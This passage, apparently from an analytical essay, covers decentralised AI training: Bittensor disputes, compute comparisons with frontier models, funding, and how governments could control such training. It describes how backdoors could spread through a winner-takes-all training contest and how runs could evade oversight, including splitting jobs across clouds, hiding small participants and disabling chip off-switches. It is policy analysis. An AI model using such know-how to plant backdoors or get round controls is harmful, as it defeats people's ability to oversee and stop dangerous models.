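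Dare's more serious charge was that Steeves effectively controlled all three people who approve network upgrades by signing them jointly. The Block noted that Steeves did not answer this. CVJ.ch's *Bittensor und TAO* had also reported that the Opentensor Foundation controlled the fixed set of approved machines that kept Bittensor's ledger, and Steeves listed that foundation as his affiliation in the Gauntlet paper. This makes Dare's charge plausible, though BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* found no independent confirmation of his accusations at the time.

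TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, which also reduced the value of pay for people working on unrelated subnets. Covenant AI's supporters and critics disagree about who harmed whom. TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor for its community, alleged that the company sold $10 million in tokens as it left. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* describes a wider concern that successful teams could use the network's rewards to get started and then take their products elsewhere. Its author has a financial interest in Bittensor's subnets, but the concern is reasonable, since an Apache licence lets everyone keep the model and nothing obliges the team to stay.

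### A contest replaces the shared run

Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 within days under the name Teutonic and promised to train a trillion-parameter model. In the new system, each participant downloads the current best model, trains it alone by any method and submits the result, rather than contributing an update to be averaged with other people's. If the submitted model has a lower loss than the current best on the same test passages, by a margin unlikely to be luck, it replaces that model. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, the network ran 2,163 such contests and replaced the leading model 203 times.

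The winning model, which has 8.6 billion parameters, scored 75.3% on MMLU, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Nobody has independently reproduced the result, but if it is right, the model beat Covenant-72B with less than an eighth as many parameters. The developers haven't named the datasets behind the contest or said whether anyone checked them for the benchmark questions, so some participants may have trained on the answers without knowing it.

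The Teutonic contest makes planted faults easier to pass on because the winner supplies the entire model, whereas an attacker in Covenant-72B controlled one of about 17 updates in a round. Everyone who tries to beat the winning model starts by copying it, including any backdoor that didn't raise its loss. Each participant also needs hardware that can train the whole model, which would be a severe limit at a trillion parameters.

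### Networks that approve their participants

Prime Intellect and Nous Research avoided many of these problems by choosing who could contribute updates. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 participants at a time. An organiser who knows the participants can ask about a strange update, remove whoever sent it and perhaps sue them. The organiser still can't detect a well-hidden backdoor, but an attacker who is identified and under contract has much more to lose.

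Pluralis tried something in between with Agora. The company's server admitted each machine and checked that it had the approved software, as Avraham and colleagues explain. This takes less work than scoring each update but protects less against a skilled attacker, who owns the machine and may be able to change what it does after the check.

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for trust in another way, because the remote machines never change the weights directly. In INTELLECT-2, the remote machines sent written answers and their own scores for them. Trusted validators checked these submissions, and separate training machines calculated the updates. Junk submissions could waste time, and cleverly poisoned answers might still influence the model.

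A blockchain is more useful when there are hundreds of contributors in many countries, some without convenient access to a bank, who want to check that the organiser has followed its own payment rule. It adds little when the organiser already knows everyone and can pay them by bank transfer. Nous coordinates its Psyche network through the Solana blockchain, which gives participants a shared record that Nous can't quietly rewrite. Participants still depend on Nous to decide who may join and what to train.

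Bittensor's largest contribution to Covenant AI was money from people who bought TAO. Prime Intellect and Nous can raise money from investors in the ordinary way, and neither has to worry that a co-founder of someone else's network will sell its tokens during a dispute.

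## How large decentralised training could become, and what it would do to controls

Covenant-72B was small by the standards of frontier companies. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant AI used for its model. As of October 2026, there seemed to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the earlier rate reported by Epoch AI, the gap was already about 3,000-fold when Covenant AI presented its model, eight months after Grok 4 came out.

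The difference in hardware is similar. Clark writes that about 20 participants trained Covenant-72B with eight B200 processors each, or about 160 in total. SpaceX's Colossus 2 cluster has 550,000 processors of the same or a slightly newer generation, about 3,400 times as many, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues later published averages that imply a much lower speed. Every 21 minutes, the network accepted about 17 updates of 11.8 million tokens each, which works out at 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI may have counted the computation the machines could perform rather than the computation that went into the model.

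### Bigger models with less training

Other developers have claimed larger decentralised models, usually measuring size by parameter count. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second connections in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B. In March 2026 it began retraining the model in public and promised to release the weights.

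A parameter count doesn't show how much training a model has had. Macrocosmos, a company that builds on Bittensor, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on only 1.1 billion tokens, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. That took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B took. Macrocosmos provided all 48 processors itself, from five American data centres, and stopped after about two days because of the cost. At Cruz's price of $1.25 per processor-hour, the run cost roughly $2,900. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for this model. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, that would have taken seven years.

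The run was still a useful engineering test, because the scattered processors trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached in one place. But in June 2025, when Macrocosmos invited anyone to help train a model of 15 billion parameters, the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and deliberate attacks.

Cruz also argues that Orion's approach is cheaper, but this is true only of the hourly cost. Sixteen of Orion's A100 processors, enough for one copy of the model, cost $20 an hour, while a Covenant participant's eight B200s cost about $50. The A100s together have less than a third of the B200s' computing power, so each operation costs about 40% more at peak speed. Orion's real advantage is that someone can join with a single processor.

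The trillion-parameter run that Steeves promised on Bittensor's subnet 3 was due in mid-to-late May, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services. By August, the subnet's leading model had 8.6 billion parameters. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, or more than fifty years at Covenant-72B's speed. At a Bittensor conference in September, another team announced an 8-billion-parameter model that had cost $6,500 to train, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

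Marin, a project that documents its training in public as it happens, began a much larger open run in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gives a target of 18 trillion tokens, which works out at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The run used computing donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation rather than machines supplied by strangers, and the team expected to finish pre-training on 1 December, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

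| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | The developer |
| Marin 535B (planned) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | A foundation |
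| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | One company |

### Growth of 20 times a year

Epoch AI found that the computation in decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier training was growing about five times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year, and a thousandfold gap would close after

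log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the 600,000-fold increase took five years, the annual rate was about 14 times, and catching up with the frontier would take six and a half years. Recent growth looks slower still. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, and Covenant AI used about eight times as much computation for the model it presented 15 months later. That is roughly five times a year, the same as at the frontier, so the gap would never close. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but a slowdown would be plausible because it is far easier to grow 20-fold from a tiny experiment than from a network that already uses data-centre servers.

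The two trends would also meet at an implausible scale. Five years of growth at 20 times a year would take Covenant-72B's computation to 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, about 3,000 times Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a 100-day run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 10 gigawatts of power. The larger run would need 300 gigawatts with the same chips over the same period. Better chips would reduce this, but even the richest companies seem unlikely to keep up that pace, let alone a network of volunteers.

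### How much computing a network could gather

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can find enough machines to catch up this decade. It uses three comparisons to estimate how large the networks might become.

The most generous limit on decentralised training is the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s. The largest data centres each hold the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total, and many chips elsewhere may be idle for long periods. If a network could borrow 1% of the stock for 100 days, and each H100-equivalent did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training. Drift between the machines' copies of the model would waste some of that computation. The owners would also have to agree to lend their chips, which they could otherwise rent out for about $750 million over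 the 100 days, at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent.

Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, shows how much computing power people have donated in practice. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over 100 days that makes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the network had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. They warn against applying its raw speed to AI, which involves very different calculations. If the machines spent only 30% of their capacity on useful training, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than twice the planned Marin run.

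Epoch AI's third comparison is with Bitcoin, whose participants own roughly $30 billion of machines and supporting equipment. The comparison is only about money, because these machines are built for Bitcoin's calculation and can't train language models. The same sum would pay for about a gigawatt of AI computing, enough to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin's participants earn a tradable reward every few minutes, and a training network would need to offer something as attractive.

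Judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer runs, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as the largest decentralised models of 2025. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth, which implies a rate of about four times a year. At 20 times a year, networks would reach a 50-fold increase in 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase in less than three years. At either rate, Epoch AI's doubt that decentralised models will catch up seems justified, though it also expects more efficient chips and training methods to keep them from falling very far behind.

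### Who pays for a model that is free

If the finished model is free to download, people can use it whether or not they helped to train it, so each of them would do better to let somebody else pay. At $2 per H100-hour, matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would cost about $700 million, before allowing for the inefficiency of training over the internet.

A donor can solve this problem for one model, as the Huang Foundation did for Marin, but has no duty to pay for the next. Volunteers might also help, although they may give less to a general-purpose chatbot than to medical research.

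Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six prominent decentralised training start-ups had raised about $145 million. If the companies had spent all of it renting processors at $2 an hour, they could have bought about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But they also have to pay staff, and their investors will want a return that a free model doesn't directly provide.

Bittensor, which pays contributors in newly created tokens, halved its daily issue from 7,200 to 3,600 in December 2025, as BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports. If all 128 subnets dropped their other projects and spent the workers' 41% share of the $1.2 million issued each day on training one model for 100 days, they could rent about 10,000 H100s at the same price. That would give them 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7% of the compute used to train Grok 4, which would be enough for an impressive model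 from a decentralised network.

The new tokens increase the supply by about 12% a year, since about 10.5 million existed when issuance halved. Holders may accept this if they expect demand for the token to grow. A free model could attract attention and raise the price for a while, but it gives holders no income. Future halvings will also cut the tokens available for training, so the price would have to double each time to keep contributors' pay the same.

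Pluralis instead proposes to charge for access and share the income, which requires keeping the weights secret. A network can therefore publish its model and rely on subsidies, or keep the model closed and try to support itself by selling access. Subsidies could probably continue to fund free models that are well behind the frontier. A free frontier model would need a donor, a government or a group of token buyers willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars with little direct return.

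### Rules that look for large data centres

Governments have often tried to regulate powerful models through the computing used to train them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and the number of training operations is a rough measure of a model's abilities.

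The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. These rules relied on figures from the companies, and Ansari notes that regulators had no independent technical way to check them.

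Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the computation set as the EU threshold, and each participant's hardware was thousands of times below the American limit for a cluster. The Marin model would also fall below the EU threshold. So far, decentralised training has not undermined these thresholds, because the models are too small for the rules to cover anyway. But a network the size of Folding@home, working at full efficiency, could exceed the EU threshold without any one participant having an unusual amount of hardware.

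### One company with many sites

Frontier companies also train models across more than one site, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single one. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for training on machines that a community contributes without a central coordinator. By their definition, Covenant-72B was only partly decentralised, because Covenant AI organised the run.

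Epoch AI worked out how one company might train a model across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would need 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre, carrying 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, more than 50 million times the upload speed of a Covenant participant. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost. The model could be trained with 100 times as much computation as Grok 4.

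This would be hard to hide, because the company would need building permits, power contracts and millions of chips. A regulator could also stop every site with one order to the company's head office. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about such training overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a frontier model. A regulator still needs to add up the computing that each company controls, since a rule covering only individual large sites would miss some of these runs.

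### A network of strangers

A regulator would have much more trouble finding small participants. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, so even 20 of them use less power than many office buildings. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the operator cooperates. Accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people trying to disguise their work. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves an observer little traffic to analyse.

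A developer could also split a training run among cloud companies so that none of them sees enough computation to report. Ansari cites a calculation that a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Splitting the run wouldn't remove the developer's duties under the EU rule, which counts all the computation used to train the model, but it would make a breach harder to discover unless the cloud companies shared their records.

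If nobody organises a training run, it is also unclear who should file the report or obey an order to stop. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, and Bittensor still wasn't in 2026. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, one foundation runs the ledger's machines and a small group controls upgrades. Steeves has published a plan to end this by around December 2027.

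Covenant AI's departure showed how a network can survive the loss of an organiser. BlockEden.xyz credits community members with restarting Covenant AI's three subnets from open-source code, although Steeves rebuilt subnet 3. To stop the training, a government that had closed Covenant AI would also have had to act against Steeves and anyone else with the code and the means to organise a new run.

### The same resistance to good and bad orders

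For many supporters, resistance to control is the reason to build these networks. The Blockworks filing describes Bittensor as an alternative to frontier models from "a handful of corporations, and increasingly the sovereigns behind them". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, calls decentralised training "a political technology" because universities, governments and independent groups could pool their computing power to train models that only about five companies can train now. He thinks decentralised training may never quite match the frontier.

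Kryś and colleagues accept that collectively owned models could reduce the concentration of power. They also see a possible advantage in private data, such as records from cars. Owners might use this data for training on their own machines without giving it to an AI company. But they worry about losing the ability to stop a dangerous model, and say that developers of decentralised AI recognise this problem but have no clear solution.

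Both sides are describing the same property, since a network that kept a model like Fable available to Legion's employees in Canada would also keep it available if the government were right about the danger. Participants could agree to obey some orders and resist others, but they would need a way to decide which, and whoever controlled that decision could shut the model off.

Decentralised pre-training seems to pose little danger now, because anyone can already download much better models than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging the networks by their marginal risk, and say that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind and defences improve. That is sensible, but staying far behind isn't enough on its own. Training methods improve every year, so a network could eventually produce a dangerous model even if it remained a thousand times smaller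 than the frontier.

### Controls that would still work

Ansari rates 20 controls on computing by how close they are to practical use. The table gives the ratings for several of these controls, with an assessment of how well each would work against the two kinds of training.

| Control | Readiness | One company's linked sites | A network of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Usable now | Effective | Fewer machines could join, but existing ones could continue |
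| Cloud companies' records and power to close accounts | Usable now | Effective for rented machines | Partly effective for rented machines, useless for private ones |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable now for large sites | Effective | Participants are too small to stand out |
| Reports above a computation threshold | Usable now | Effective | Effective only if someone is responsible for the run |
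| Inspections | Usable now | Effective | Too many places to visit |
| Counters and off switches inside chips | Need research | Potentially effective | Potentially effective on new chips |

Decentralised training would weaken export controls less than other controls, because training over the internet needs at least as much computing power as training in a data centre, and often more. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant for this reason. They also point out that large companies can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent, and will still have more chips.

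Limits on the connections between chips look much less promising. One proposal would limit chips to one gigabyte per second when communicating with chips outside an approved group. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded at about one seventieth of that speed, so the limit would not have affected them. A limit on connections inside each group of eight processors might have affected them, and Kryś and colleagues suggest placing more emphasis in export controls on the equipment for those connections and on the speed of chips' memory.

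Counters inside chips would have to be linked to one another, because a single chip's total would not look unusual. Covenant-72B's training comes to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for each of its 160 processors, and one H100 can do four times that in a year of ordinary work. Off switches could be more powerful. In one design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed if its licence expires. But Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough machines, and participants who own their chips could try to disable them. Other countries would also have good reason to object, because a remote switch on every chip would give the governments that controlled it far more power than Washington used against Fable.

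### Further training of published models

Even a small network can improve a model someone else has published. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, according to work that Ansari cites. For the largest Chinese models, 1% would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what Covenant AI's network has already used. Reinforcement learning also works well over slow connections, and Transformer notes that a shift towards it could make training harder for governments to track.

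The participants would still need machines that can run the model, which for Kimi K3 means at least twenty H100s at each site. Smaller models would be much easier to run. A network could therefore add a dangerous ability to a published model long before it could train an equally good model from scratch. Restricting the chips needed for a large new training run would do little to prevent this. A government would have a better chance of preventing it by requiring tests, before publication, of what people could add to the model with modest further training.
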